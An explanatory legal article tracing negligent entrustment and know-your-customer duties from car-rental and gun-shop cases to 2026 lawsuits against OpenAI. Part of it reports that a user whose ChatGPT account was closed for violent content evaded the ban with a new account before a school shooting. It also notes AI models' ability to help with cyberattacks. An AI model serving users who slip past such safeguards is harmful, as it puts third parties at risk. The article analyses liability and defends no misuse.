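# Negligent entrustment and customer screening for access to frontier AI models

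## What are negligent entrustment and know-your-customer duties?

Negligent entrustment is a common-law rule, meaning that judges developed it case by case. It makes a person liable for handing over a dangerous thing when they knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would probably misuse it. Most of the cases concern cars and guns. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from statutes and regulations. They require a supplier to find out who a customer is and to watch for warning signs. Banks and exporters have had versions of these duties for years.

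Negligent entrustment and know-your-customer duties both bear on whether a company that lets someone use a powerful AI model can be made to pay when that person uses it to hurt a stranger. Lawsuits filed in 2026 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raise this question, and legislatures have done little to settle it. In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of such models "anemic". Until that changes, he argues, most of the governing will fall to tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue.

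### Negligence, with a borrowed car

Negligent entrustment is a branch of negligence. The Kansas Supreme Court gives the standard elements of negligence in *Shirley v Glass*: the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the plaintiff suffered damage.

A woman lends her car to her nephew, who runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist has a straightforward negligence claim against the nephew. He owed reasonable care to people on the road (duty), he failed to take that care when he ran the light (breach), and the collision broke the cyclist's leg (causation), leaving the cyclist with the injury, a hospital bill and lost wages (damage).

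The claim against the aunt is harder because she was not driving. Courts start from the rule that nobody has a general duty to protect people from third parties. Writing for Maine's highest court in *Zachary Wilson v. Elizabeth Gurney et al*, Hjelm (2026) repeated that this holds "even where one knows the third party is or could be dangerous". There are exceptions for special relationships, such as an innkeeper's with a guest, and for defendants whose own acts created the danger, though Hjelm stresses that the second exception is narrow. Entrustment partly resembles that second exception because the aunt herself handed over the keys.

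Suppose a woman lends her nephew a car and he hits a cyclist. If she believed he was a careful driver and had no reason to think otherwise, the cyclist has no case against her. But if she knew he had lost his license after a second drunk-driving crash, she may be liable for her own carelessness in lending him the car, in addition to whatever he owes for his driving.

The aunt's carelessness alone does not make her liable. Viorst (2018), in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities*, a practitioner's guide to Colorado law, explains that the supplier is liable only if the recipient goes on to injure someone negligently or on purpose. If the nephew drives perfectly and the cyclist swerves into him, the aunt is not liable, however foolish the loan was. A supplier can be liable for a recipient's intentional wrong if the injury was foreseeable, which matters for AI because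 the feared misuse is mostly deliberate. A claim can fail for lack of foreseeability, as in a Colorado decision Viorst cites, which cleared a gas station that had sold a cup of gasoline to a man who then threw it on someone and set him alight.

### The wording of the rule

Lawyers usually take their definition of negligent entrustment from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* of 1965. A Restatement is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. It has no legal force of its own, and courts may adopt, adapt or decline to follow any section. The Tennessee courts recognize the tort as the Restatement defines it. Colorado's supreme court drew on both of the relevant sections in 1992. A South Carolina court refused to adopt either one in *Gadson v. ECO Services*, according to the treatise section *C. Elements Defined*. This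 section describes the common pattern, but a given state may depart from it.

Section 390 is the entrustment rule itself. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable physical thing, "directly or through a third person" for someone else to use. The supplier is liable for resulting physical harm if he "knows or has reason to know" that the user is likely, "because of his youth, inexperience, or otherwise", to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm to the user or to others whom the supplier should expect to be endangered.

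Much of the rule's scope comes from the phrase "or otherwise". Under Kansas law, as set out in *Martell v Driscoll et al*, a driver is incompetent if age, inexperience, a physical or mental condition or known habits of recklessness leave him unable to drive with ordinary care. The nephew's drinking would qualify. His bad temper probably would not, unless he was known to drive recklessly when angry.

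Under § 308, which is wider, it is negligent to let a third person "use a thing or to engage in an activity" under one's control if one "knows or should know" that the person intends or is likely to create an unreasonable risk of harm to others. Permission is enough, even if no chattel is involved and nothing is handed over, and the text expressly mentions intention. Under an official comment quoted by the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Cindy Lockhart, et al vs. Susan Carlyle* (2019), the defendant has control if the third person may use the thing only with the defendant's consent and the defendant has reason to believe that refusing consent would stop that person. The aunt's loan falls under both § 308 and § 390, which another comment describes as a "special application" of § 308.

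Under the Restatement, suppliers include sellers, lessors, donors and lenders. A supplier must have owned or controlled the item, however. A Missouri court held that a mother was not liable even if she had paid for her reckless son's car, because she had never owned or controlled it. In Colorado, at least, it is enough that the defendant had control at the moment of the handover, so someone who lends a car cannot avoid liability by showing that she had no control over it afterward.

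Courts have been cautious about extending § 390 beyond chattels, or movable property. In the Maine case, decided in July 2026, an intruder shot the plaintiff during an unruly party at a house that a mother had left in her daughter's charge. The plaintiff asked the court to extend the rule to the house, and it declined. Hjelm noted that the state's earlier decisions had all involved chattels, most of them vehicles, and that a wider rule would disrupt how people use and insure their property.

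### "Reason to know" and "should know"

The test is whether the supplier had "reason to know" under § 390 and whether he "should know" under § 308. These phrases mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but § 12 of the Restatement defines them differently, and the difference determines whether a supplier may stay ignorant.

A person has reason to know a fact when they already have information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it. They should know a fact when a reasonably careful person fulfilling their duties to others would have discovered it. According to Viorst, only the "should know" standard imposes a duty to use reasonable diligence to discover the fact. Colorado's appeals court drew the same distinction in 1998 and described § 390 as the harder test for a plaintiff to meet. Prince reprints the passage in *Negligent Entrustment*, a chapter of an open textbook.

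In the earlier example, the aunt knows of the danger if she sat beside her nephew the last time he drove drunk. She has reason to know if he comes for the keys smelling of whiskey, with a fresh dent in his own car's bumper, even if she convinces herself that he is fine. If he seems well and she doesn't check his driving record, which shows two convictions, then at most she should have known, and only if she had a duty to check, which § 390 does not impose.

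A "should have known" test for negligent entrustment does not always require a supplier to investigate the recipient, although the wording suggests such a duty. Michigan's supreme court adopted that test, and Kelly (1982) applied it for the state's court of appeals in *Buschlen v Ford Motor Co*. Ford had supplied metal dies to a parts maker, and a worker there lost his left hand when a power press malfunctioned. A jury awarded $414,000. The evidence showed only that Ford would have discovered unsafe practices at the plant if it had asked. The court of appeals first upheld the verdict, then reversed it on reconsideration, holding that a supplier has no further duty until it has notice of something peculiar about the particular recipient.

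Not knowing is not always a defense. In *Zdunek v. Thomas*, an older Wisconsin case, the court relied on the general rule that a person who has fair reason to inquire, and the means to do so at hand, is treated as knowing whatever a proper inquiry would have shown. It also quoted the definition of "reason to know" from the Restatement on contracts, which includes having information that would lead a careful person to find out the fact. That definition is looser than the one in torts, which makes the standard a little less clear. An aunt who smells the whiskey and deliberately doesn't ask faces liability under either definition, but one who has noticed nothing usually does not.

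### Know-your-customer duties

A know-your-customer rule removes that protection. A legislature or regulator requires a class of suppliers to establish who their customers are, judge how much risk each one carries, and keep watching for red flags, which are facts about a customer or transaction that oblige the supplier to inquire before going on. These duties vary by supplier. A bank must verify a customer's identity even when it has no reason for suspicion, whereas an exporter of sensitive goods may have to do little more than follow up signs that the stated buyer or purpose is not the real one. If the aunt had been under a strict rule of this kind, she would have had to read her nephew's license and pull his driving record before giving him the keys. She would have broken the rule by skipping the check, even if he had driven home sober and hurt nobody.

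The whole subject turns on this contrast. Entrustment punishes a supplier for ignoring what he knows, and KYC requires him to find out.

Negligent entrustment alone therefore gives a supplier little reason to investigate its customers, since an owner who asks no questions may fare better in court than one who asks and ignores the answer. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem in AI companies' research on their own models, where fear of liability may discourage them from investigating and disclosing dangers that almost nobody else can find. His point concerns the models, but the same reasoning seems to apply to their users. Know-your-customer duties also interact with entrustment, because a firm that screens its customers, whether by law or by choice, creates a record of what it knew that could support an entrustment claim.

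### Models, accounts and the harms at issue

Ramakrishnan describes a model as a complex mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train today's general-purpose models on enormous collections of data, including much of the text on the internet, and then improve them with other methods. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build nearly all of them. Their generality matters for entrustment because it makes it harder to say what a user "likely to misuse it" looks like. A car is for driving, so people know what a bad driver looks like, but the same model may draft a lease, repair a program or help to plan a crime.

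How the user reaches the model matters even more. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet. Chat websites work in much the same way. Users normally have an account that links their requests to an email address, a payment card or a company name, and the developer can log the account's activity and limit or close the account. The developer still may not know who is typing, because many accounts belong to businesses that build the model into their own products and serve thousands of customers through them.

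A developer who publishes a model's weights, or parameters (the numbers that training produces), lets anyone with suitable hardware download the model and run it. Users don't need an account, the developer sees no log of what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. Providing access through an API is roughly like the aunt lending her car while being able to follow every turn her nephew takes and cut the engine from home, whereas publishing weights is more like leaving any number of cars on the street with the keys in them.

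A victim might also sue for breach of the general duty of reasonable care, which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, take to cover frontier developers already. They imagine a company that releases a system without carefully evaluating it for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards, after which a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think many courts would hear such a case but others would not. The company's fault in that case lies in how it released the system to everybody, whereas a narrower entrustment claim would allege that it should not have given a particular user access, given what it knew about him.

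The relevant harms are serious violence, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons, where the victims never dealt with the developer. Ramakrishnan notes that some models are arguably better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the risk of cyberattacks is more than hypothetical. Cyberattacks also fit the rule worst, because Section 390 covers only physical harm. If an attack shuts down a hospital's equipment and a patient dies as a result, that is physical harm, but a company that only loses a week's sales would need another ground to sue on.

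## What have suppliers of cars and guns had to know about the recipient?

Courts have worked out how much a supplier must know about the recipient mainly in cases about cars and guns. The most relevant cases for a company serving the public involve dealers, rental firms, gun shops and, more recently, businesses that deal with customers only through an app or a website, all of which mostly serve strangers. The decisions partly conflict, and much of the conflict comes from state statutes rather than from the tort itself.

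### Paying for a car and selling one

Luella Wilson, an elderly widow in Vermont, gave her grandnephew the money to buy a car. She knew that he had no driver's license, had failed the driving test several times and abused alcohol and other drugs. Before the sale, she told the salesman about the missing license and the failed tests. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*, she lent him $6,300, and a few weeks later he drove off a bridge after drinking and smoking marijuana. His passenger, Mark Vince, was seriously injured and sued Wilson, the dealer and the salesman.

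In *Vince v. Wilson*, the trial judge let the jury decide the claim against Wilson, who had never owned the car, and it found for Vince. The judge threw out the claims against the salesman and the dealer, which had already sold the car. Writing for Vermont's supreme court, Mahady (1989) held that a jury should decide the claims against all three. He reasoned that the carelessness lies in putting a car into the hands of someone unfit to drive it, and that whether the defendant owned the car is only one factor to weigh. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the dealer was liable. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Wilson faced a bill of $950,000 and was fighting to keep her house and savings.

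Courts in other states had held defendants liable only if they owned the car or had a right to control it. Mahady cited an Illinois court that cleared a father who had sold a car to his son, knowing that the son drank and had no license. A Missouri court cleared a dealer who had repaired a car and then returned it to its obviously drunk owner. But Maryland's highest court had held a father liable for paying for a car for his son, whom he knew to be an irresponsible driver. Mahady agreed with the Maryland court and with a leading treatise that described the restrictive decisions as looking "definitely wrong".

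The knowledge requirement has kept the Vermont rule from extending very far. A later plaintiff sued a snowmobile dealer that knew its customer was an alcoholic who had recently started drinking again. The plaintiff argued that the dealer should have foreseen that the customer would get drunk and mishandle the snowmobile. In a ruling the Vermont Judiciary has put online, the trial judge thought this fell far short of the knowledge required. Nobody claimed that the customer was drunk when she bought the snowmobile or that she had told the dealer she planned to drink.

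In Florida, a dealer with far better information about the buyer escaped liability altogether. Nora Newry's restricted license let her drive only with a fully licensed driver beside her. On a test drive she nearly crashed twice, and once the salesman had to grab the wheel to keep the car from hitting a bus. Back at the lot, he told a colleague that she would not drive one block without an accident. Newry returned, bought the car and offered a ride to an old friend, Junie Horne. About a mile down the road, Newry lost control and hit a tree.

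A jury awarded Horne $195,000, but an appeals court set the award aside, and five of the seven justices of Florida's supreme court agreed that the dealer owed her nothing. Shaw (1988), in *Horne v. Vic Potamkin Chevrolet, Inc*, relied partly on a state statute under which a dealer that had completed a genuine sale no longer counted as the owner for purposes of civil liability. Florida courts had long read the statute as ending the seller's responsibility, and the legislature had not changed it. Shaw thought the legislature should make any new policy.

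He also doubted that courts could confine the claim to sellers who happened to notice a buyer's incompetence in the normal course of a sale. He expected that once knowledge could make sellers liable, they would have to investigate how well their customers drove, which would put a new and uncertain burden on ordinary commerce.

Kogan, dissenting, thought the statute was irrelevant because it dealt with liability for what happens after a sale, while Horne was complaining about the decision to sell. He thought a dealer who had watched a customer nearly hit a bus need only decline the sale, without having to investigate anyone, and that juries routinely decide what people knew. He also saw no reason to hold someone liable for lending a dangerous driver a car but not for selling them one.

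Kogan seems to have the stronger argument about knowledge, since the salesman's own prediction left very little to investigate. In *Gary Fronrath Volkswagen, Inc. v. Munsey*, Florida's District Court of Appeal followed the majority's rule in *Horne* and found no liability, even though the dealer knew that the buyer had no license, helped him get financing and insurance, and put a temporary tag on the car. The buyer had an accident three days later that injured the plaintiff. But the statute makes *Horne* a weak guide for other states. New Mexico's supreme court attributed the *Horne* decision in part to that law, in a 2021 passage that Syfert's *Horne v. Vic Potamkin Chevrolet, Inc* page reproduces.

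### How much must a rental company find out?

A rental company still owns the car it rents out, so the argument over completed sales does not arise. The parties in these cases dispute how far the company must look into the customer's past.

Early on July 18, 1981, Dennis Ege drove a rented Hertz car into a tree while drunk, seriously injuring his date, Joan Osborn. He had been sober when he picked up the car and had shown a valid California license. He had two drunk-driving convictions, the more recent about seven years old, and the state had once suspended his license for six months.

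Osborn argued that Hertz should have asked Ege whether he had a record of drunk driving, whether he had ever lost his license or been refused insurance, and whether he intended to drive drunk. Sims (1988), in *Osborn v. Hertz Corp*, questioned what Hertz could have done with the answers. The legislature had already decided how long a drunk driver should stay off the road, and Ege had served his suspension. Refusing him would have added a penalty the legislature had not imposed, and refusing everyone with old offenses would have hurt many people who needed rental cars for work. Sims compared asking about Ege's intentions to asking Russian diplomats whether they are spies. Hertz could rely on the license to screen drivers.

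By the time the California Court of Appeal decided *Flores v. Enterprise* (2010), a rental company could look up a driving record electronically. Alexander Dederer had rented a car from Enterprise, looked down to adjust the stereo, and struck and killed the plaintiffs' son. He had convictions for driving under the influence from August 2002 and May 2003, but his license was valid and he had shown no sign of impairment at the counter.

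The parents had evidence that other major rental companies did check records. They argued that the industry's practice was to refuse anyone with such a conviction in the previous 48 months, and that Enterprise had considered electronic checks but rejected them everywhere except New York because the checks cost more than the accidents. They said a jury should decide whether a prudent company would have run the check.

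The court disagreed. California's Vehicle Code requires an owner to make a "reasonable effort or inquiry" to find out whether a driver has a license, but explicitly does not require the owner to ask the Department of Motor Vehicles. A rental company meets the requirement by inspecting the license and comparing signatures. The court read these provisions as the legislature's decision about how much checking is enough, and left it to the legislature to require more. Because the court found no duty to search, it did not rule on whether searching was the industry standard.

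A federal judge had taken a different view five years earlier in *Snyder v. Enterprise Rent-a-Car*, where a renter with a suspended license killed someone while driving drunk. The judge thought a jury should decide whether a prudent company would have checked the license. The evidence might even have supported punitive damages, because it suggested the company knew it would inevitably rent to unlicensed drivers and had decided that the losses would be cheaper than checking licenses. The California Court of Appeal in *Flores* declined to follow *Snyder*, which predated an important state supreme court ruling on the same statutes.

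These statutes can also help a victim. In *McKenna v. Beesley* (2021), an owner let an unlicensed person drive without checking for a license. The California Courts opinion explains that an owner who skips a check that a statute requires may have "constructive knowledge" of the driver's unfitness, which means that the law treats him as knowing what he failed to find out. A jury may then refuse to accept his ignorance as an excuse.

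Car dealers in California have no such duty to ask. An earlier decision, *Dodge Center v. Superior Court*, held that no statute required a dealer to check a buyer's license, so a dealer that had failed to ask was not liable for selling to an unlicensed driver. A dealer that knows the buyer cannot drive faces more legal risk, because California, unlike Florida, has allowed entrustment claims over car sales. The newsLINK Group (2026) tells dealers that selling to an unlicensed buyer is lawful but warns that it could still lead to a claim.

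### What the gun shop saw and heard

Thomas Knapp began drinking on the morning of December 14, 1987. By his own account, he had drunk a fifth of whiskey and a case of beer by the time he drove from a Florida bar to a K-Mart and bought a .22 rifle and a box of bullets. He went back to the bar, followed his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, as she left with friends, rammed their car off the road and shot her at the base of the neck. She survived but was left quadriplegic.

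The clerk testified that Knapp had not seemed drunk. But Knapp's handwriting was illegible on the form that federal law required the buyer to complete, so the clerk filled in a second copy himself and had Knapp initial the answers. Kitchen's experts said that anyone who had drunk that much would have been visibly intoxicated. The jury found K-Mart negligent. An appeals court reversed because it read Florida's criminal gun laws as ruling out the claim.

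The Florida Supreme Court restored it in *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corporation* (1997). The court applied § 390 to a retailer who sells a gun to someone it knows or should know is drunk. It confined *Horne* to its facts, noting that a statute limited the car dealer's civil liability and no such statute protected K-Mart. The criminal statutes, if anything, reflected public concern about guns in the wrong hands. The court also drew on an older Florida rule that anyone dealing in firearms must use the highest degree of care because firearms are so dangerous.

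K-Mart had a policy against selling guns to drunk customers, and the trial judge told the jury that a breach of this policy was evidence of negligence. The appeals court ruled that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial on that ground as well. The Florida Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place, so its decision does not support the idea that a company's own rules define what the law requires of it.

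The opinion cites similar cases. In *Angell v. F. Avanzini Lumber Co.*, a woman with glazed eyes laughed and flirted while buying a rifle, repeatedly aimed it at the clerk's head, and killed a man soon afterward. A Washington shop owner put a gun and ammunition in front of a visibly drunk customer, who walked half a block back to a tavern and shot someone. In Mississippi, a store gave a pistol and ammunition to an apparently deranged man who had taken alcohol and drugs, and he used them to take another customer hostage. Mississippi's supreme court went a little further than the others by expecting a gun dealer to have some safety procedures in place, not merely to react to what a clerk noticed.

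In *Buczkowski v. McKay*, by contrast, the buyer took ammunition off a self-service shelf without help, and Michigan's supreme court held that the retailer could not reasonably have foreseen the shooting. The Florida justices distinguished the case because K-Mart's clerk had to fetch the rifle and help with the paperwork, and so spent time face to face with Knapp. They also thought that selling a gun carries a more foreseeable risk than selling ammunition alone.

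Several of these shooters intended the harm they caused, but that does not defeat the claim. An official comment to § 390, which the Florida Supreme Court quotes, covers a recipient who can use the thing safely but has "a propensity or fixed purpose to misuse it". The supplier must still have reason to know of that purpose. In *Jacoves v. United Merchandising Corp.*, a California sporting-goods store sold a rifle to a psychiatric patient who killed himself with it. The entrustment claim failed because the store neither knew nor had reason to know what he intended.

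A shop can also learn from someone other than the buyer that a sale would be dangerous. Product Law Perspective's *PLCAA Challenged in Politics and in the Courtroom* (2016) recounts that Janet Delana phoned Odessa Gun & Pawn in Missouri and asked the manager, Derrick Dady, not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. Two days later, Dady sold the daughter a gun and ammunition. She shot her father dead within an hour, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

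The trial court threw out the entrustment claim, holding that Missouri did not recognize such claims against sellers. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (Teitelman, 2016), the state's supreme court unanimously reversed that decision and held that the mother's negligent entrustment claim could go ahead, although her ordinary negligence claim could not. The shop then had to answer the claim that it had sold the gun after receiving a specific warning about the buyer. The court did not decide whether the shop was liable.

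### The federal immunity act

The split in *Delana* between two kinds of negligence claim comes from the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which Congress passed in 2005 after many cities sued the gun industry. The Kansas City public radio station KCUR (2016) explains that the act gives gun makers and dealers broad immunity from civil suits, with several exceptions, including negligent entrustment. A victim who can show that a shop knew enough about the buyer may therefore still get to a jury, while one who argues that the shop was careless in general will usually lose before trial.

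The act has its own definition of negligent entrustment, in 15 U.S.C. § 7903(5)(B). It covers a seller who supplies a gun or ammunition for another person's use when the seller "knows, or reasonably should know" that the person is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and the person then does so. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* borrows the quoted words.

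This wording is closer to "should know" than to the "reason to know" of § 390, and in principle that helps plaintiffs. It probably does not require a shop to investigate every customer, just as Michigan's similar wording did not require Ford to inspect its parts maker. The definition also does not create a claim where state law has none, so the Missouri court had to decide whether its own common law recognized the tort.

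### What a clean background check settles

Federal law requires a licensed gun dealer to have the buyer complete a questionnaire, Form 4473, and to submit the buyer's details to the national background-check system. It is also a crime to sell a gun or ammunition to anyone in certain listed groups, such as people with felony convictions, if the seller knows or has "reasonable cause to believe" that the buyer is in one. The Missouri Court of Appeals quotes that language in a suit over an ammunition sale to someone who was allegedly in the country unlawfully. Federal law doesn't require a background check for ammunition sales, but some states do.

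A background check covers what the statute requires, and it may miss what the dealer has just heard. In *Shirley v Glass*, the Kansas case mentioned earlier, a grandmother went into a gun shop with a man named Russell, who inspected a shotgun. By her account, the seller asked Russell whether he had been "a good boy", and Russell said no, he had a felony conviction. The seller then proposed to see whether grandma had been a good girl. The seller denied this exchange. The grandmother signed the form as the actual buyer, below a printed warning that someone buying on another person's behalf is not the actual buyer. As the Kansas Supreme Court recounts it, the dispute was over what the seller had learned about the man who would end up with the gun, which a check on the grandmother could not have revealed.

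Critics of *Delana* objected that the sale had complied with state and federal law. Prince Law's *The Devastating Impact of the Recent Missouri Supreme Court Decision* (2016), an article by a firm that practices gun law, stressed this point. The objection has some force, because a dealer wants to know in advance which customers it may serve, and a relative's phone call may be mistaken or malicious. But under the usual common-law rule, complying with a statute does not rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have done more. The Florida Supreme Court cited that rule in *Kitchen*, where the sale to a drunk adult had broken no criminal law.

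*Flores* is mostly consistent with this if we distinguish searching for danger from noticing it, although the California court treated compliance with the statute as sufficient. The statute specifies how much an owner has to search, and the court refused to require more. But the court also said that a company that has inspected the license can still be liable if the customer appears impaired at the counter. Kitchen and Delana were not asking for a longer search. They each alleged that the seller had already seen or heard signs of the danger, and no statute required the seller to ignore them.

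### Manufacturers several steps away

A gun manufacturer normally sells to distributors, who sell to shops, who sell to the public. It may know nothing about the person who fires a particular gun, even if it knows a lot about how criminals get guns.

In 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, arguing that the companies had marketed and distributed their guns carelessly. Nobody ever found the gun used to shoot Stephen Fox, a surviving victim, so the plaintiffs proposed dividing the damages among the manufacturers by market share. A federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the manufacturers owed a duty of care in marketing and distribution, and whether a court could apportion liability by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2001), the court answered no to both questions in an opinion by Wesley.

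The plaintiffs' main problem was that they could not link any one manufacturer to any one criminal. They also argued negligent entrustment, and the court accepted that a gun maker could in principle be liable for supplying a distributor it knew was feeding the illegal market. But the plaintiffs objected to broad categories of sales and had no such evidence about particular distributors.

A New York appeals court later distinguished *Hamilton* in *Williams v. Beemiller*, where the plaintiffs alleged a connection between the defendants and the wrongdoers. According to the passage reproduced by the New York Appellate Digest (2013), the *Hamilton* plaintiffs lost for lack of such a connection. A manufacturer's distance from the shooter is therefore not a complete defense, though it makes the necessary knowledge much harder to prove.

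In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, families of victims of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued instead that selling a military-style weapon to civilians at all was negligent entrustment, because some civilian was bound to misuse it. The killer had used a semiautomatic rifle that his mother had bought legally. Connecticut's supreme court rejected the argument in 2019 because entrustment requires a reason to think that the direct recipient is likely to misuse the item, and the families had alleged no such reason about the distributor, the shop or the mother. The court allowed a separate claim about unlawful marketing to go forward.

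### When nobody meets the customer

In January 2026, the California Court of Appeal decided *Tavares v. Zipcar, Inc.*, a case about a company that rents cars to customers it never sees. Zipcar checks a driver's license when someone applies for membership, and members then reserve cars by phone and unlock them with a card. Mohammed Ismail, a student in Davis, drank at a party on the night of March 31, 2020, and reserved a car for midnight. The app asked him for a date, a time and a location. Less than ten minutes after driving off, he hit a tree, and the crash left his passenger, Mauricio Tavares, paraplegic. Tests about an hour later measured Ismail's blood alcohol at .095 and .099 percent.

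Tavares conceded that Zipcar did not know Ismail was drunk, but argued that it had a duty to find out. Traditional rental companies may not give keys to a customer who appears drunk, and Tavares said Zipcar should not escape that rule by removing the counter where someone would have noticed. Ismail testified that he would not have made the reservation if Zipcar had had a way to check on him. The argument is strong on its face, because without such a duty a company could reduce its legal risk by avoiding contact with its customers.

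The court rejected it, again because of a statute. California had exempted membership services such as Zipcar from inspecting licenses at each rental, and the legislative history named Zipcar as an example of the business model. The court reasoned that because the legislature had allowed rentals without an employee present, it must also have meant to excuse these companies from judging whether a renter looks drunk. The court also refused to require alcohol sensors in the cars. It did not consider whether general policy factors, such as foreseeability and the burden of precautions, would have led to the same result without the exemption. The decision therefore gives only limited support to a remote supplier that has no such exemption.

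In 2012, a gunman who had bought thousands of rounds of ammunition online killed twelve people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. The parents of one victim, Jessica Ghawi, sued the online sellers, arguing that it was careless to sell through websites that did nothing to screen buyers. In *Phillips v. Lucky Gunner* (2015), a federal judge dismissed the case under the federal immunity act and a similar Colorado law. The entrustment exception did not apply because the parents had alleged no facts showing that the sellers knew or should have known that this customer was dangerous.

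Lucky Gunner was also a defendant in litigation over the 2018 shooting at Santa Fe High School in Texas, where a 17-year-old killed ten people. He had bought ammunition from the company's website, and the families alleged that it had done nothing to verify his age. Federal law forbids the sale of handgun ammunition to anyone the seller knows or has reasonable cause to believe is under 18, so the families, unlike the Aurora plaintiffs, could tie the missing check to a specific legal prohibition. Lucky Gunner settled the case in 2023 and agreed to verify its customers' ages. The settlement set no precedent, and it remains an open question whether a seller that never asks a buyer's age can have "reasonable cause to believe" the buyer is under 18.

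### Knowledge about one person

In the claims that have succeeded, or at least reached a jury, the supplier usually knew something about the particular recipient without having done much to find it out. Wilson knew her grandnephew, and she had told the salesman about him. The main exceptions are Mississippi's demand for safety procedures and California's license rule, which is based on a statute.

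A recipient's bad record alone may not be enough to make the supplier negligent. Sims thought that Hertz would not have been negligent even if Ege had told it about his drunk-driving convictions, since he was sober at the counter and the state had given him back his license. The Vermont snowmobile ruling supports the same view. These courts wanted a sign of danger in the transaction itself, such as slurred speech or a warning about the particular buyer and gun. A long-standing weakness could count if the supplier knew it still affected the person's ability, as with the grandnephew who had never managed to pass his driving test.

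Courts have given even less weight to a supplier's knowledge that some of its customers will do harm. Osborn tried to add a claim that Hertz had deliberately ignored the certainty that a share of its renters would drive drunk. Sims answered that this theory would make the makers of baseball bats, hammers, lawnmowers and skis liable for acts they could not reasonably control. *Hamilton* and *Soto* apply much the same reasoning to guns. Of the decisions here, only *Snyder* took seriously the idea that a company might be at fault for pricing in the harm and declining to check, and the California court refused to follow it.

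Section 390 treats sales and loans alike, as do Vermont's court and Florida's gun decision. Ownership matters more for a separate kind of liability, which some states impose on a car's owner without proof of carelessness. At the time of *Flores*, California capped this liability at $15,000 for one person's death or injury, and the parents settled for that amount. Federal law now protects rental companies from this kind of liability, as the California Court of Appeal confirmed in *Tavares*, but not from claims based on their own negligence.

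Lending also gives a supplier more chances to learn about a customer. A shop decides once, based on what it knows at the sale, while Zipcar decides again with every reservation. Its agreement with Ismail let it end his membership for driving while impaired, but the court noted that Zipcar did not know of him doing so before that night. If Zipcar had received a report of an earlier drunken trip and left his account open, Tavares would have had a much better case, because he could have relied on what the company already knew.

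## How is the claim being made against OpenAI?

Zipcar had received no earlier report about the student who crashed its car, but OpenAI had closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violent content. She then opened another account, and eight months after the closure, in February 2026, she attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, at age 18. Forty-one lawsuits over the shooting are now before one federal judge in San Francisco, and an early one includes a claim for negligent entrustment. OpenAI also faces suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and a stalking victim has sued it in a California state court. No court has decided whether any of these claims is legally valid, and no jury has heard evidence, so the facts known so far are allegations and whatever OpenAI has conceded.

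### An account closed and another opened

Van Rootselaar first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. At the school she killed five students and a teacher, injured about two dozen other people, and then killed herself. Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered catastrophic injuries at the school, is the plaintiff in one of the suits. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), her suit alleges that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning".

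OpenAI does not dispute the outline of these events. It has said that it closed the account that June without telling the police, and that Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account. It says it learned of the second account only after the shooting. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in April 2026 regretting that nobody had alerted the authorities.

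The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, decided that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI says it concluded that the conversations did not show the credible and imminent risk it requires for a referral. These accounts could both be true if the investigators recommended a call and someone else decided against it.

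Thirty suits filed on September 2 allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision and denied that public relations had played any role.

An entrustment claim depends little on who overruled whom, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If the investigators thought Van Rootselaar was a credible threat, OpenAI had that information even if an executive disagreed with them.

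### The re-entrustment theory

Gebala's suit, *M.G. v. Altman*, reached the federal court on April 29, 2026, with negligent entrustment as its second cause of action. Her lawyers argue "re-entrustment," meaning that OpenAI took ChatGPT away from someone it had reason to think dangerous and then let that person use it again.

The theory rests on OpenAI's decision to serve Van Rootselaar again after what it learned from her first account. When she opened that account, OpenAI had no information about her, and § 390 of the Restatement did not require it to look for any. Its software later flagged her, its staff reviewed the account, and the company decided to shut her out. OpenAI therefore already had information about her when she signed up again, in her real name, and it supplied the same service. To complete the claim, Gebala must show that Van Rootselaar then used ChatGPT in the dangerous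 way this information suggested, and that her use helped cause the shooting.

Suppose the aunt takes back her keys after finding her nephew drunk at the wheel. A month later, he gives his own name to the assistant who looks after her keys and borrows the car again. The aunt can truthfully say that she didn't know he had the car. The cyclist he hits will answer that she already knew enough about him to refuse him the car, and that her own arrangements let him have it back.

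OpenAI showed that it could refuse her access when it closed the account, which is strong evidence of control. The closure is weaker evidence of danger, because a company may ban people for writing violent things without believing that they will do them. What a flag proves is a large question of its own.

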